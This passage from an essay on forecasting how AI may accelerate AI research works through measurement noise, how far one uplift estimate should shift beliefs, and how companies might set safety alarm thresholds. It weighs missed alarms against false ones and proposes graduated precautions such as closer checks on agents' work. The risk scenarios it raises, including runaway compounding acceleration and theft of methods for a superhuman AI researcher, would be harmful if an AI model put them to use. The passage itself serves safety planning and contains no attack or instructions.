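Measurement errors matter more as the feedback loop gets stronger. At a gain of 9% per ECI point, one extra point eventually becomes about 2.3 points. At 12% it becomes 4.5, at 14% it becomes 11, and at 16% it grows without limit. No survey or trial of AI uplift is precise enough to distinguish 14% from 16%. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration become large differences in when things happen.

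Noise should also limit how far one new result moves a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 and a 96% chance that the factor is only 1.2. An assessor then reports 1.7.

| Standard error of the assessor's estimate | New probability that the true figure is 1.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 49% |
| 0.3 | 14% |

METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so an error of 0.3 is more realistic than 0.1. A forecaster who began as sceptical as the AI Futures Project's model and had only this number to go on should still be doubtful. Other evidence, including companies' own statements, justifies a bigger change of view. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have changed their views months earlier and that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a fully superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

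Measurements can also come too late. Detecting a doubled rate of progress from released models can take about a year and a half, but in the faster column of the compounding example, the pace rises from 2 to 32 times its old level in 11 months. If acceleration compounds that quickly, public data will confirm it only after most of it has happened. Internal scores help because companies have them months before the public does.

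### Late alarms and false ones

A safety threshold makes a decision depend on a noisy estimate. Suppose a company has to take a burdensome precaution when its measured acceleration passes a set level, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.4.

| Alarm level | Chance of an alarm if the true figure is 2 | Chance of an alarm if it is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 4% |
| 1.7 | 77% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 31% |

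An alarm set at the level the company is worried about will fail to go off half the time when the true figure is at that level. If both true figures are equally likely and a missed alarm is as bad as a false one, 1.7 is the best of these settings. If a missed alarm is ten times as bad, 1.5 is clearly better, even though nearly a third of harmless cases will set it off.

If progress is compounding, a missed or late alarm could do serious harm, because a company can't go back and do the safety work that was needed before a dangerous model existed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a sudden rise in capabilities leaves less time to build technical and social safeguards, and that one company or government could gain a large lead over the rest. Lifland and colleagues add that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for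 training one.

False alarms also do harm. A company that stops work for three months over a false alarm loses revenue and may let a less careful rival take the lead. After two or three false alarms, managers will also be tempted to raise the threshold or explain away the next reading.

Matching the response to the strength of the evidence reduces the harm from both mistakes. At a measured acceleration of 1.5, a company could check its agents' work more closely, repeat the measurement every month and bring in outside assessors. These steps would do little harm if the alarm proved false. The company could wait for stronger evidence before pausing development, as long as it had already planned how to pause. Preparing early would also meet Mowshowitz's test that a plan should work whether self-sustaining acceleration arrives in 2027 or much later.
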